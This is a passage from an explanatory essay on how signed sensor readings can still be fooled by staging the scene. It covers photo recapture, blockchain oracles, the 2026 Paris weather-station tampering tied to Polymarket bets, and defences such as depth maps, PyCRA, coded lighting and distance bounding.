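| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The paper gives the iPhone's false alarm rate as 0.02%, but a single mistake in 44 scenes would be 2.3%, so the figure is probably a fraction mislabelled as a percentage. The Samsung did worst on pictures that mix real objects with reproductions, such as a person in front of a screen, so a builder can't assume that any depth sensor will do. At the iPhone's full depth resolution, analysing one photograph took 69 seconds on average on a machine with a powerful graphics card. The depth map also made each file about 27% larger.

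The method fails when the original is flat. If the wholesaler edits a delivery note and photographs it on a screen, both depth maps are flat, so they match. The same goes for contracts, receipts and identity cards, which people have obvious reasons to forge. A life-size model with the right shape and surface should also pass. The phones' sensors reached only about eight metres, but Liu and colleagues think a screen large enough to use from further away would be too expensive for most forgers.

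Their test comes closest to a published trial of recapture against signed capture, but it used ordinary phones running prototype software. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a commercial camera that signs its pictures.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that a signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. Supported Sony cameras therefore add depth information to the signed file. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* says this information comes from the autofocus system, which also produces a map showing the photographer what is in focus.

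A phone's depth sensor has its own opening, so a forger could in principle hold a small screen in front of the camera lens while the depth sensor measures a real room behind it. Sony's camera rules this out by capturing the picture and the depth with the same sensor, through the same lens.

Sony's system may have a different weakness. Autofocus systems of this kind usually estimate distance from the way light enters the lens, and a close-up lens changes that. It can make a flat print half a metre away look like a flat scene at infinity, as a distant mountain range does. There is no public information on whether Sony's software can detect this. Sony promises "a high degree of accuracy" but gives no error rates, and there seems to be no independent test.

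Only subscribers to Sony's paid validation service can check the depth information. Everyone else can check the C2PA signature and the editing history with free tools, but a recapture will pass those checks. A news organisation with a subscription can publish a link to a report of Sony's result, though its readers then rely on Sony's verdict. Sony notes that some of its cameras don't support the depth check. One of these, the PXW-Z300 video camera, signs its footage, so a Sony signature doesn't guarantee that a file has depth information.

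### Asking the subject to move

Face recognition systems have dealt with recapture for longer, because people used to fool them with printed photographs. Some now use liveness prompts, which ask the person to perform a random action, such as turning their head or blinking. A forger can't pass this test with a print, but can pass it with a recorded video of the requested action, so four recordings can beat a system that chooses among four actions. Software that replaces the forger's face with someone else's in live video lets the forger respond to any prompt they can perform themselves.

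Prompts to blink or turn the head also need a cooperative person in front of the camera, so they don't work for photos of a dented car or a crowd at a riot. For scenes like these, the challenge would have to be part of the scene, for instance an unpredictable pattern of light.

### Sound

Friedman also intended his design for audio recorders, which would sign each block of sound. A recorder like this in front of a loudspeaker signs whatever the loudspeaker plays.

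Replayed sound is harder to detect with a single microphone than a replayed image is with a camera, because the microphone measures only the air pressure at one point and records nothing equivalent to a depth map. Replaying may still leave traces. A small loudspeaker reproduces deep notes badly, and a recording made in one room and played in another has the echoes of both. A forger can buy a better loudspeaker, and can avoid the double echo by starting with a sound that has no room echoes, such as one recorded outdoors or a computer-generated voice.

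A tenant who wants to prove that the dog next door barks at three in the morning could play a recording of a dog. A sound meter beside his bed would correctly measure 70 decibels and sign the reading. A second microphone would help show which direction the sound came from, but he could put the loudspeaker against the neighbour's wall.

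## Contracts that pay out on a measurement

The tenant with the recording of the dog still has to convince his landlord, who can come and listen at three in the morning. Some contracts pay out without a person judging the evidence. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by a fixed rule. The buyer could put the €20,000 price of the chilled food into one. At 06:00 the program pays the wholesaler if thermometer 0417 has reported nothing above 5 °C, and otherwise returns the money to the buyer.

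A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. They all run the same program and have to arrive at the same result, so they can't each look up a temperature on a website that might give them different answers. Instead, a service called an oracle has to send them the reading in a signed message. The computers can check who signed the message and apply the contract's rule to the number in it, but they can't check whether the number is true, a limitation known as the oracle problem.

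Gamblers tampered with weather measurements long before blockchains existed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 newspaper report of speculators stopping up the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers.

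The oracle problem has three parts, and these frauds attack different ones:

- **Did the source say this?** A forger could send the newspaper a bulletin that the weather office never issued.
- **Did the reporter pass it on faithfully?** The altered figures in St. Louis fail here. A reporter can also hold a figure back or deliver it late.
- **Is it true?** A bribed official issues a genuine bulletin with a false temperature. With a blocked rain gauge, the official and the messenger can both be honest and the figure is still wrong.

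The Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures on it. A digital signature is a much better way to detect changes to a report, but it can't correct a reading that was wrong because the pipes were blocked.

### What the oracle designs answer

The simplest remedy is a signed feed, in which the source signs its own data, as thermometer 0417 does. The contract checks the signature, so anyone can deliver the reading. Whoever delivers it can still withhold it. If the source publishes a provisional figure and later a corrected one, that person can also choose the more favorable figure, unless the contract specifies which one counts.

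Most sources publish their data on a website without signing them. A visitor's browser can verify that a page came from the right site, but the visitor can't prove this to anyone else. After the opening exchange, the site and the visitor protect their messages with secret keys that both hold, so the visitor could have forged the page.

Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell presented in 2016, avoids this problem by using a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. A program inside it connects to the website, checks the site's certificate, extracts the number and signs it with a key that never leaves the processor. Attestation shows users which program holds the key. The server's owner can block the connection but can't change the number without extracting the processor's keys through a physical attack such as WireTap or TEE.fail.

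DECO, which came from some of the same researchers in 2020, needs no special processor and no help from the website. The reporter visits the site together with a second party, the verifier, and each holds only part of the key that authenticates the site's messages, so the reporter can't invent one. The verifier reveals the missing part of the key only after the reporter has committed to the data he received. The reporter can then prove a statement about the page, such as that the temperature on it is above 21 °C, without showing the verifier the rest. Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust that the verifier and the reporter didn't collude.

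Another approach is to take the median of several reporters' answers, which is the middle one when they are put in order. If a reporter stays silent, the contract can still go ahead with the others.

A contract can also rely on an answer that people can challenge by putting down a deposit. Someone proposes an answer and deposits, say, $500. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to deposit the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands. Otherwise, a wider group votes, and the loser forfeits the deposit. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, has used a system of this kind called UMA for many of its markets.

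| Remedy | Did the source say this? | Did the reporter pass it on faithfully? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed feed | Yes | He can't alter it but can withhold it | No answer |
| Town Crier | Yes, if the processor is secure | He can't alter it but can withhold it | No answer |
| DECO | Yes, if the verifier is honest | Yes, for the pages he chooses to prove | No answer |
| Median of several reporters | Yes, if most are honest | Yes, if most are honest | Only if they measure separately |
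| Disputes with deposits | Yes, if someone checks | Yes, if someone checks | Only if the contract's wording allows it |

The last entry depends on the contract's wording. Suppose the contract is about "the highest temperature recorded at this station", and someone heats the station's thermometer to 22 °C. An objector who can prove the heating should still lose the dispute, because 22 °C is what the station recorded. To let voters consider the heating, the contract would have to refer to the temperature of the air, or to the figure that the weather service stands by a week later, which would make bettors wait a week for their money.

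### Five reporters and one thermometer

Suppose the highest temperature of the day was 18 °C, and five reporters each send the contract a figure. Three are honest and two have bet on a hot day:

| | Five reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two liars | 18, 18, 18, 22, 99 | 35 | 18 |
| Three liars | 18, 18, 22, 22, 99 | 35.8 | 22 |
| All honest, but someone heated the thermometer | 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 22 |

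Two liars among five reporters can't move the median outside the range of the honest reports. If the median were higher than every honest report, the three highest reports, including the median, would all have to come from liars, but there are only two liars.

In the last row, nobody lies, but the five reporters all read the same thermometer, so they pass on the same wrong number. A signed feed or a trusted processor would only add proof that they passed it on correctly.

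Adding reporters doesn't protect against tampering with a thermometer they all share. Suppose each reporter independently has a 10% chance of lying, and someone heats the thermometer on 1% of days. With five reporters, the chance that at least three lie is 0.86%, so the contract is open to a wrong answer on about 1.8% of days. With 21 reporters, the chance of a lying majority falls to about one in 700,000, but the contract still gets a wrong answer on 1% of days. Reducing that figure requires giving the reporters separate instruments.

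### Paris, April 2026

In spring 2026, Polymarket settled its daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris using readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

Early in the evening of 6 April, the station's temperature reading jumped by about 4 °C within 12 minutes. No neighbouring station recorded anything similar. Reported peaks range from 21.1 °C in Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays the New York Times, to 22.5 °C in Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

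The temperature reading jumped again on 15 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall as usual, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. The humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Antena 3 reports a rise from 16.1 °C at 21:00 to 22.2 °C at 21:30, and a return to 16.1 °C half an hour later. Antena 3's figures look like whole degrees Celsius that somebody converted to whole degrees Fahrenheit and back, which turns 16 into 16.1 and 22 into 22.2.

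Heating alone would explain the drop in humidity. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so if air at 60% relative humidity warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without gaining moisture, its relative humidity falls to about 44%. A gust of warm, dry air would have a similar effect, but it should have reached other stations too.

Each spike set the day's highest temperature, which decided the bets. People had staked about $1.4 million in total on the two days, and the volume on each day was more than double the usual. The best-documented winner is an account called xX25Xx, which its user later deleted. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* reports that the account staked $119 on 15 April, 20 times its typical bet, and made a profit of $21,398.

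Reports disagree about what the bet was. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim say in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the user bet on 22 °C. The Straits Times says the user bet that 18 °C would not be the day's highest temperature, which fits what Ta Nea reports from the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps. Those odds implied that the winning side had only about a 0.6% chance, as one would expect for a bet against 18 °C placed in the evening, when the day's high seemed settled.

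Kennedy and colleagues put the winnings on 6 April at $14,000, and Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) puts them at $16,500. Euronews (2026) gives almost €30,000 for that day, but this is probably the total for both days.

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system, an offence similar to the one in Xi'an. It told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data. It has not said publicly what the findings were.

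The popular explanation, a battery-powered hair dryer, is conjecture. Euronews calls it an unverified rumour, and bettors on Polymarket's forums have also suggested a lighter, a laser and boiling water. Steam would normally raise the humidity, so the readings of 15 April count against boiling water. They are consistent with a hair dryer, which Shrestha and colleagues showed in 2015 can keep a sensor several degrees too warm, but this doesn't show that anyone used one.

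If someone did tamper with the sensor, the station wouldn't have been hard to reach. Clubic describes a barrier one metre high beside a public road, with no camera pointing at it. One of Polymarket's forum moderators had assured users that airport stations were better guarded than others. After the suspicions became public, somebody fitted a small padlock to the door of the sensor's shelter.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, so they still depended on a single station. It made no public announcement and didn't reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea.

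According to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website for promoting illegal gambling, and Polymarket (2026) is challenging the order. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that the tampering investigation was still open at the end of August. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have reported an arrest, a charge or a finding about the cause.

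### What a signature would have changed

If someone heated Météo-France's probe at Charles de Gaulle, a signing chip inside it would not have changed whom Polymarket paid. The probe really would have been at 21.9 °C, so the chip would have signed that reading and every check would have passed, as with the ice in the cold store.

A signature would have mattered if the culprit had changed the number after the probe measured it, for instance in the station's data logger or on Météo-France's network. Investigators can't rule this out just because the hair dryer is a more appealing explanation, but with signed readings they could have tested it in minutes. If the signature on the 21.9 reading had failed, they would have looked for someone with access to the computers; otherwise, they could have concentrated on people who had been near the fence.

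### When staging pays

Let *s* be the chance that staging moves the reading far enough, and *G* the amount the contract then pays. Let *C* be the cost, including the stake, *q* the chance of being caught, and *F* the penalty expressed as a sum of money. For someone who cares only about the average result, staging pays when

*s* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *F*

This is close to the formula for the tachograph magnets, but it allows for an attempt that fails without anyone being caught.

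The reported stake on 15 April was $119, and the contract paid $21,517, which is the stake plus the profit. The other numbers are assumptions: a hair dryer and the journey cost $100, heating works half the time, and a penalty is equivalent to losing $100,000. (According to Ta Nea, the maximum under French law is seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, but a first offender might get much less.) The left side is then $10,758 and *C* is $219.

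| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Average gain from staging |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000 | $8,540 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $5,540 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $540 |
| 20% | $20,000 | −$9,460 |

Staging stops being profitable when the chance of being caught reaches about 10.5%, or 9.5% if the court also takes back the winnings. With a low fence, no camera and an account that Polymarket didn't tie to a verified identity, someone might well have thought his risk was below that. Staging would look equally attractive to anyone who could get to the station, so this doesn't show that the owner of xX25Xx heated anything.

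Most of a builder's defences against staging change one of these five numbers. The most direct is to cap the payout. If no one could win more than $1,000 on a day's temperature at the same odds, a 0.4% chance of being caught would be enough to make staging unprofitable. But a cap per account does little if one person can open 22 accounts, so the market also has to identify its users. The French regulator criticised Polymarket for having no system to do this.

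A cap also limits only one contract, and the same reading may settle others. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the anomaly, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when conditions there cross a set limit. To estimate *G*, a builder would have to add up every bet and policy that depends on the sensor, including those other companies will write next year.

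The wording of the contract affects *C*. The Paris bets depended on the day's maximum, so a few minutes of heat could decide them. If they had depended on the 24-hour average, heating the probe by 5 °C for an hour would have raised the result by only 0.2 °C. To raise it by a full degree, someone would have had to stand beside a public road heating the probe for almost five hours, which would have made him much easier to catch. An average is less of an obstacle to the wholesaler, who owns the building and can tamper with the measurement all night.

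When a contract pays everything on one side of a limit and nothing on the other, a small manipulation can earn the whole payment. Under the cold store contract, lowering the highest reading from 5.1 to 4.9 °C earns the wholesaler €20,000. If the payment instead fell evenly from €20,000 at 5 °C to nothing at 8 °C, the same change would earn him €667. He would still gain the full €20,000 by making a store at 8 °C look like one at 4 °C, so a gradual payment discourages only smaller frauds.

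Adding random noise to the price used for settlement can also discourage manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who holds a contract on an asset's closing price and moves that price by trading the asset. With enough noise in the model, the contract pays half its value on average whatever she does, so manipulation stops being profitable. But the contract also stops protecting its holder against a fall in the price, since the average payout no longer depends on the price. A little noise may still be useful for discouraging small pushes.

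A locked enclosure and a camera would raise the chance of catching someone who tampers with the station, but someone has to pay for them. Météo-France runs the station so that aircraft can take off and land safely, and earns nothing from the bets. People who settle contracts on a public instrument therefore rely on security that someone else designed for another purpose. Hallali points out that pilots and controllers use the same readings, so a bettor who heats the probe also puts false data into their calculations.

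### Working with imperfect sources

Still, insurers and markets have always used imperfect sources. They can tolerate false readings if the errors are rare and cheap enough to include in the price, as a shop does with theft.

If a policy pays a farmer $1,000 when the temperature at a certain station goes above 35 °C on a certain day, and the chance of this is 10%, the insurer expects to pay $100. If faults and fraud also trigger the policy on 1% of cooler days, the expected payment rises to $109. The farmer may be willing to pay $9 more for a policy that pays at once and needs no inspector. He already accepts a larger source of error, because his field is some distance from the station and may be hotter or cooler.

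Experience with weather markets supports the reply. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, studied five years of bets on temperatures in seven American cities on Kalshi, another prediction market. After the first hour of trading, the forecast implied by the prices had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast across all the cities combined. It was more accurate in six of the seven. The markets produced useful forecasts even though each bet depended on one named station.

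The comparison doesn't distinguish a forecaster who understands the weather from one who heats the sensor with a hair dryer, because both can forecast the station's reading accurately. Widespread tampering is still an unlikely explanation for a lead that lasted through the day and covered most of the cities.

The weaker part of the reply is the assumption that errors stay rare. A worn sensor fails equally often whether $1,000 or $1 million depends on it, but people have more reason to heat a sensor when the payout is larger. If the farmer's policy paid $1 million, false readings would probably not stay at 1% of the cooler days. If they rose to 30%, the insurer would expect to pay $370,000 for protection worth $100,000 to an honest farmer. Honest farmers would stop buying at that price, and the remaining customers would be mainly those who planned to heat the sensor.

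The reply therefore holds for contracts with small payouts, but weather betting is outgrowing them. Kalshi told Claims Journal that its weather and climate trading was up 500% from the year before and on track to reach $1.1 billion a year. Individual bets can stay small, but more of them will depend on each weather station.

Kalshi has responded by having The Weather Company, which runs weather.com, check readings before bets are settled. The company compares them with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. On 15 April, this check would probably have stopped a jump to 22 °C that no other station shared. But if the winning bet in Paris was against 18 °C, a reading of 19 °C would have been enough. Someone could have produced that reading in the late afternoon by warming the probe very slightly, and a high of 19 °C is plausible for Paris in April.

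## Adding evidence about the scene

Most evidence that a buyer can add to a signed reading, like The Weather Company's comparison with nearby stations, stops some ways of staging the scene but not others. The buyer therefore has to test each addition against someone who knows about it and is trying to get around it. Extra sensors usually cost the least. Challenges sent into the scene and timed radio signals need special equipment, and an inspector charges for every visit.

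### Three thermometers and one block of ice

Suppose the buyer hangs three thermometers in the cold store, and someone who tries to fool any one of them succeeds with probability 0.1. If success with one makes success with the others no more likely, the three are independent, and he fools them all with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the thermometers hang side by side, one block of ice makes all three read too low, and the probability stays at 0.1. The extra two still help when a thermometer breaks.

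Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between. The wholesaler might spread the thermometers around the room but move the warm pallets out to the loading dock, which fools every thermometer at once. Say he manages this with probability 0.02, and that his other methods work on one thermometer at a time and bring the total for each back up to 0.1:

| Thermometers | Fully independent | One act fools all with probability 0.02 | Side by side |
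|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, a fourth or fifth thermometer adds almost nothing. The buyer would gain more from a counter on the dock door.

Sensors also lose their independence when the same skill can fool all of them. Suppose one wholesaler in ten knows how to keep a probe cold and always succeeds, while the other nine always fail. A wholesaler picked at random then fools any single thermometer with probability 0.1. But one who fools the first will fool all three, even if they hang on different walls and he needs three blocks of ice. Adding thermometers of the same kind raises his costs slightly, whereas fooling a different kind of sensor may require a skill he lacks.

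This is why the humidity and the neighbouring stations were useful evidence in Paris, and why tachographs now have a satellite receiver and some cameras record depth. In the cold store, the buyer could add an electricity meter to the cooling unit. A failing unit would probably use an unusual amount of power, and ice by the probe wouldn't hide that. A capable wholesaler could plug a heater into the same circuit to make up for the power the unit wasn't using, but he'd have to get the amount and timing right all night.

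As more sensors are added, faking the readings becomes more like actually cooling the room. Suppose the cooling unit normally removes heat at a rate of 5 kW, or 180 million joules over ten hours. A kilogram of melting ice absorbs about 334,000 joules, so replacing the unit for that long takes about 540 kg of ice. If the wholesaler spreads that much ice around the room so that every sensor reads cold, the food will stay cold.

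The buyer can get some of this benefit cheaply by hiding sensors. The food producer could pack a small signing thermometer into 3 of the 40 pallets without telling the wholesaler which. If 20 pallets get warm, the chance that all three hidden thermometers are among the cold ones is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 = 11.5%

They also measure the temperature next to the food, so the buyer needs a smaller allowance for the distance between probe and stock. The wholesaler might search for them with a radio detector, so they should store their readings and transmit nothing until delivery.

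Adding sensors also adds false alarms. If each of three sensors gives an odd reading for innocent reasons on 1% of nights, the buyer has to investigate about 3% of nights. There is no accepted way to calculate how much a set of sensors proves together. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose controlling advanced AI with hardware that checks mathematical proofs, and much of that hardware would depend on sensors. Their list of open problems includes a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor information.

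### An active sensor that goes silent

A passive sensor, such as a thermometer, measures whatever energy reaches it, while an active sensor, such as a radar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a defence for active sensors. It relies on the measured object only reflecting the sensor's signal, so nothing should come back if the sensor stops sending.

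The main example is the sensor that measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. A coil produces a magnetic field, a toothed metal ring on the wheel disturbs it, and the frequency of the disturbance gives the speed. An attacker with a second coil can add a false frequency. In a simulation, a falsely low speed reading from one rear wheel made a car braking on ice skid off the road.

PyCRA adds a test to the sensor's normal work:

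1. The sensor picks a random moment and switches off its coil.
2. Its own signal takes time to die away, so it predicts the fading signal from a mathematical model of its electronics.
3. It subtracts the prediction from what it measures, squares the difference and averages the result over the silent period.
4. If the average is above a threshold based on normal noise, the sensor reports an attack.

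If an attacker keeps transmitting while the sensor's field is off, the sensor detects him immediately. A better attacker monitors the field and stops transmitting as soon as it fades. But his coil's signal also takes time to fade, and he can't switch off early because he doesn't know when the sensor will turn off its field.

Shoukry and colleagues tested this on the toothed ring of a Mazda RX7, which they turned with a motor so that the true frequency was 71 Hz. A second coil sent false frequencies from 60 Hz to just over 400 Hz. In more than 30 experiments, detection depended on how long the attacker took to stop transmitting. A sensor measuring 10,000 times a second could reliably detect attackers who took 500 to 700 microseconds, and one measuring 30,000 times a second could detect those who took 100 to 200 microseconds. According to the researchers' survey of commercial parts, a coil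 strong enough for the attack takes much longer than 200 microseconds to stop transmitting.

In more than 90 further experiments, the researchers used the silences to work out which frequencies were false, so that the sensor could keep reporting the true speed. This was harder, and it worked only if attackers took about 10 to 15 milliseconds to go quiet.

The attacker also has to notice when the sensor starts again. PyCRA makes this difficult by restarting with a weak signal that is hard to distinguish from noise. If the signal is a third of its normal strength, he needs about nine times as long to detect it with the same confidence. He can guess instead, but each wrong guess puts his signal into a silent period. If he guesses too early with probability *α* at each silence, the chance of catching him within *K* silences is at least

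1 − (1 − *α*)^*K*

With *α* at 1%, 300 silences catch him with a probability of at least 95%.

Which side wins depends on their equipment, and the attacker can buy better equipment too. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) described a way to evade timing-based detectors and concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors yet existed.

More important for staging, Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker can't touch the sensor and that the object being measured is "trusted and incapable of being compromised". A sensor in the roof of a grain silo, for example, might measure how full the silo is by sending down pulses of sound. PyCRA would probably catch someone who plays false echoes at the sensor from a loudspeaker. If he instead puts a board just below the sensor, the board reflects sound only when the sensor sends some, so the silo appears full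 and PyCRA finds nothing wrong.

PyCRA is therefore useful where an attacker can reach the signal but not the object, such as when a passing car interferes with another car's radar. It doesn't help the cold store, because thermometer 0417 is passive and has no signal to switch off.

### A chip that answers differently when it is warm

Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, in *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation*, found a way to challenge a temperature sensor. They use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a chip whose answers to a challenge depend on tiny, accidental manufacturing differences. Engineers usually try to make a PUF's answers independent of temperature, but Rührmair and colleagues chose a design whose answers change as it gets warmer.

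In the cold store example, the buyer first keeps the chip at each temperature of interest, sends it many random questions and records the questions and answers in a private list for that temperature. The buyer then gives the chip to the wholesaler. When the wholesaler later claims that the chip is at 4 °C, the buyer sends some questions from the 4 °C list and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. Nobody should be able to predict the answers without having the chip at that temperature. The buyer uses each question only once, because the wholesaler could save the answer and reuse it.

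The researchers tested one chip from 27 to 75 °C, in steps of 4 °C, with a million questions. Between any two of these temperatures, at least 3.1% of the answers differed. When they repeated the questions at the same temperature, at most 1.4% of the answers were unstable, so they could tell the temperatures apart.

The margin is narrow, so a proof needs about 1,600 questions to separate 3.1% from 1.4% with a 1% chance of error in either direction. The cold store's 61 readings would use nearly 100,000 questions a night, and the buyer would have to prepare that many for every temperature the wholesaler might claim. The chip would also need to work below 27 °C and in much finer steps than 4 °C.

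The chip holds no secret key that a thief could copy, and no wire runs between a probe and a signer, so the circuit that always supplied 3 °C to the thermometer would have nothing to connect to. But the proof covers only the temperature of the chip. If the wholesaler puts ice next to the chip, it will be cold and give the right responses.

The chip would be more useful among the goods. *Secure Goods Supply Chain and Key Exchange with Virtual Proof of Reality* (Gao, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2015) proposes virtual proofs of temperature, location and destruction for goods in a supply chain. A wholesaler who wants a misleadingly low temperature reading from a chip in the middle of a pallet has to cool that part of the pallet or take the chip out.

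Rührmair and colleagues also proved the distance between two objects. They made silicone blocks full of glass beads, shone a laser through two of them and recorded the speckled pattern behind. When they removed the blocks and put them back at the same distance, the patterns differed by 8.7% on average. When they changed the distance, the patterns differed by 36.3%. The paper's conclusion gives a resolution of 0.13 µm, but the results give 130 µm for a change in height and 5.45 mm along the laser beam, so 0.13 µm is probably a unit error.

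To prove destruction, the researchers enclose one block in another that nobody can remove without melting or dissolving it. The owner first answers questions about the double block, then about the inner block alone, which shows that the outer one has been destroyed. A similar method could stop the contractor who photographs a new pump and then puts the old one back, but only if the old pump already contained such a block. The researchers doubt that this method can prove the destruction of arbitrary objects.

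### Lamps with a hidden code

The lamps in a room can also carry a challenge. Michael, Hao and colleagues make lamps flicker by tiny, random-looking amounts between 2 and 9 times a second (*Noise-Coded Illumination*, 2025). Any camera in the room records the flicker, even if its owner doesn't know about the method. Someone who knows the flicker pattern can then calculate how much light from the flickering lamps reached each part of the picture.

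Suppose a lamp has a brightness of 100 and the code changes it by +1, −1, −1 and +1 over four frames. A wall that reflects half the light has the values 50.5, 49.5, 49.5 and 50.5 in the video. The analyst multiplies each value by the code, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared code values:

(50.5 − 49.5 − 49.5 + 50.5) / 4 = 0.5

This recovers the wall's reflection of one half. A forger who pastes in a grey object with a constant value of 50 gets

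(50 − 50 − 50 + 50) / 4 = 0

The object is black in the analyst's picture, as if the lamp had never lit it. Real video contains noise, so the analyst needs many more frames.

The code also shows when each part of a video was filmed. Michael and colleagues filmed an interview and edited it so that the guest seemed to support fake political videos. The code showed that the answers came from a sound check, before the interviewer asked the questions. It can also reveal where someone cut out a word or changed the speed.

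Researchers tried the method in nine real settings, including a public event where the audience of more than 100 people didn't notice the flicker. A suitable lamp costs less than $50, although they had to modify its electronics. Outdoors, sunlight masked the code at first, and they could recover it only by concentrating on shaded parts of the picture. Fast movement, overexposure and heavy compression also weaken the evidence.

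A forger can change an object's colour without disturbing the code by multiplying its brightness by the same amount in every frame, which makes this edit especially hard to detect. The researchers also tested several attacks that assume the forger knows about the lamps. Most of these attacks left visible traces, but the researchers don't claim to have anticipated every attack.

For a signed video, the coded lamps should make recapture harder. A screen supplies its own light, so the lamps would mostly reveal a flat sheet of glass, and an old recording made under them would carry an old code. The lamps wouldn't expose someone acting out an event in the room, because they light him like anyone else. They also have to belong to someone who isn't trying to deceive the viewer, since a wholesaler who controls the code could stage the scene and supply the matching light.

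### Timing an answer

Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, and nothing travels faster. If the buyer's radio beacon sends thermometer 0417 a question and receives the right answer 1 microsecond later, the signals have travelled at most 300 metres there and back. The thermometer is therefore no more than 150 metres away. In general, for a round trip of time *t* and a speed of light *c*,

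distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

This technique, called distance bounding, works only if the thermometer answers almost instantly. If the buyer allowed a millisecond for computing a signature, a cheat with a faster chip could use nearly all of that time for the signal's round trip and answer from almost 150 km away.

In 1993, Brands and Chaum published a solution that times the exchange of single bits. The thermometer first chooses a list of random bits and sends the beacon a value that commits the thermometer to that list. The beacon then sends a random bit, and the thermometer compares it with the next bit on its list and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. After, say, 20 rounds, the thermometer reveals the list and signs the whole exchange. Anyone too far away has to send each answer before the beacon's bit arrives, so they have a one-in-two chance of guessing each answer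 and about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing all 20.

Timing the key's answer protects against relay attacks, in which thieves forward the radio messages between a car and its distant key. If the key is 30 metres away, its answer takes at least 0.2 microseconds. A car that accepts only answers that arrive within 0.02 microseconds will open only for a key within three metres.

The question and the answer must both travel at the speed of light. Sound takes about 29 milliseconds to cover ten metres, so if the question were ultrasonic, accomplices could forward it by radio and make a distant device seem close.

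Delayed signals can give a satellite receiver a false position, but in distance bounding they only make the thermometer seem further away than it is.

### Two accomplices and an empty spot

One beacon can only place the thermometer inside a circle. With three beacons around the cold store, the buyer can calculate the thermometer's position. If a lone cheat claims to be inside the triangle formed by the beacons but is elsewhere, he is further from at least one beacon than he claims, so he can't answer that beacon in time.

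*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) proves that no classical protocol for verifying position is secure against several cheats working together if position is the only thing that distinguishes an honest device from a cheat. This holds for any number of beacons, even if the cheats have limited computing power.

The attack is easiest to follow with two beacons, A and B, 300 metres apart. A device claims to be halfway between them. Each beacon sends half of a question, and the device needs both halves to answer. The halves reach the midpoint after 0.5 microseconds, so an answer from there should reach both beacons after 1 microsecond.

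Nobody is at the midpoint, the claimed location. One accomplice stands 50 metres from A and the other 50 metres from B. A's half reaches the first accomplice, who keeps a copy and forwards it 200 metres to the second. The second already has B's half, so he computes the answer and sends it the last 50 metres to B. The signal has covered 50 + 200 + 50 = 300 metres, which takes 1 microsecond. The first accomplice answers A in the same way, so both beacons get the right answer on time.

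A protocol can work if the cheats have some other limitation. Chandran and colleagues showed this for questions sent as a burst of data so large that accomplices can store only part of it. Rührmair and colleagues also note several impossibility results for protocols that use quantum signals, even though nobody can copy such signals perfectly.

For the cold store, a more practical way to limit the accomplices is to keep the key in a single chip. They then can't compute the answers themselves and have to forward the beacons' questions to the chip. If the chip isn't where they claim, at least one beacon will get its answer late. The proof of location is then as good as the protection of the key, as with a signature.

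It also proves only where the chip is. The buyer could put one on every pallet to check that none was left on the loading dock overnight, but the wholesaler might peel the chips off and leave them in cold storage. To prevent this, the chip has to break when someone removes it.

### Visits and locks

An inspector can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a block of ice. If the inspector comes on a randomly chosen 5% of nights, a wholesaler who stages the scene on one night has a 5% chance of meeting the inspector. The chance rises to 40% for 10 nights and 90% for 45. Random visits are therefore much better at stopping repeated fraud than a single large fraud.

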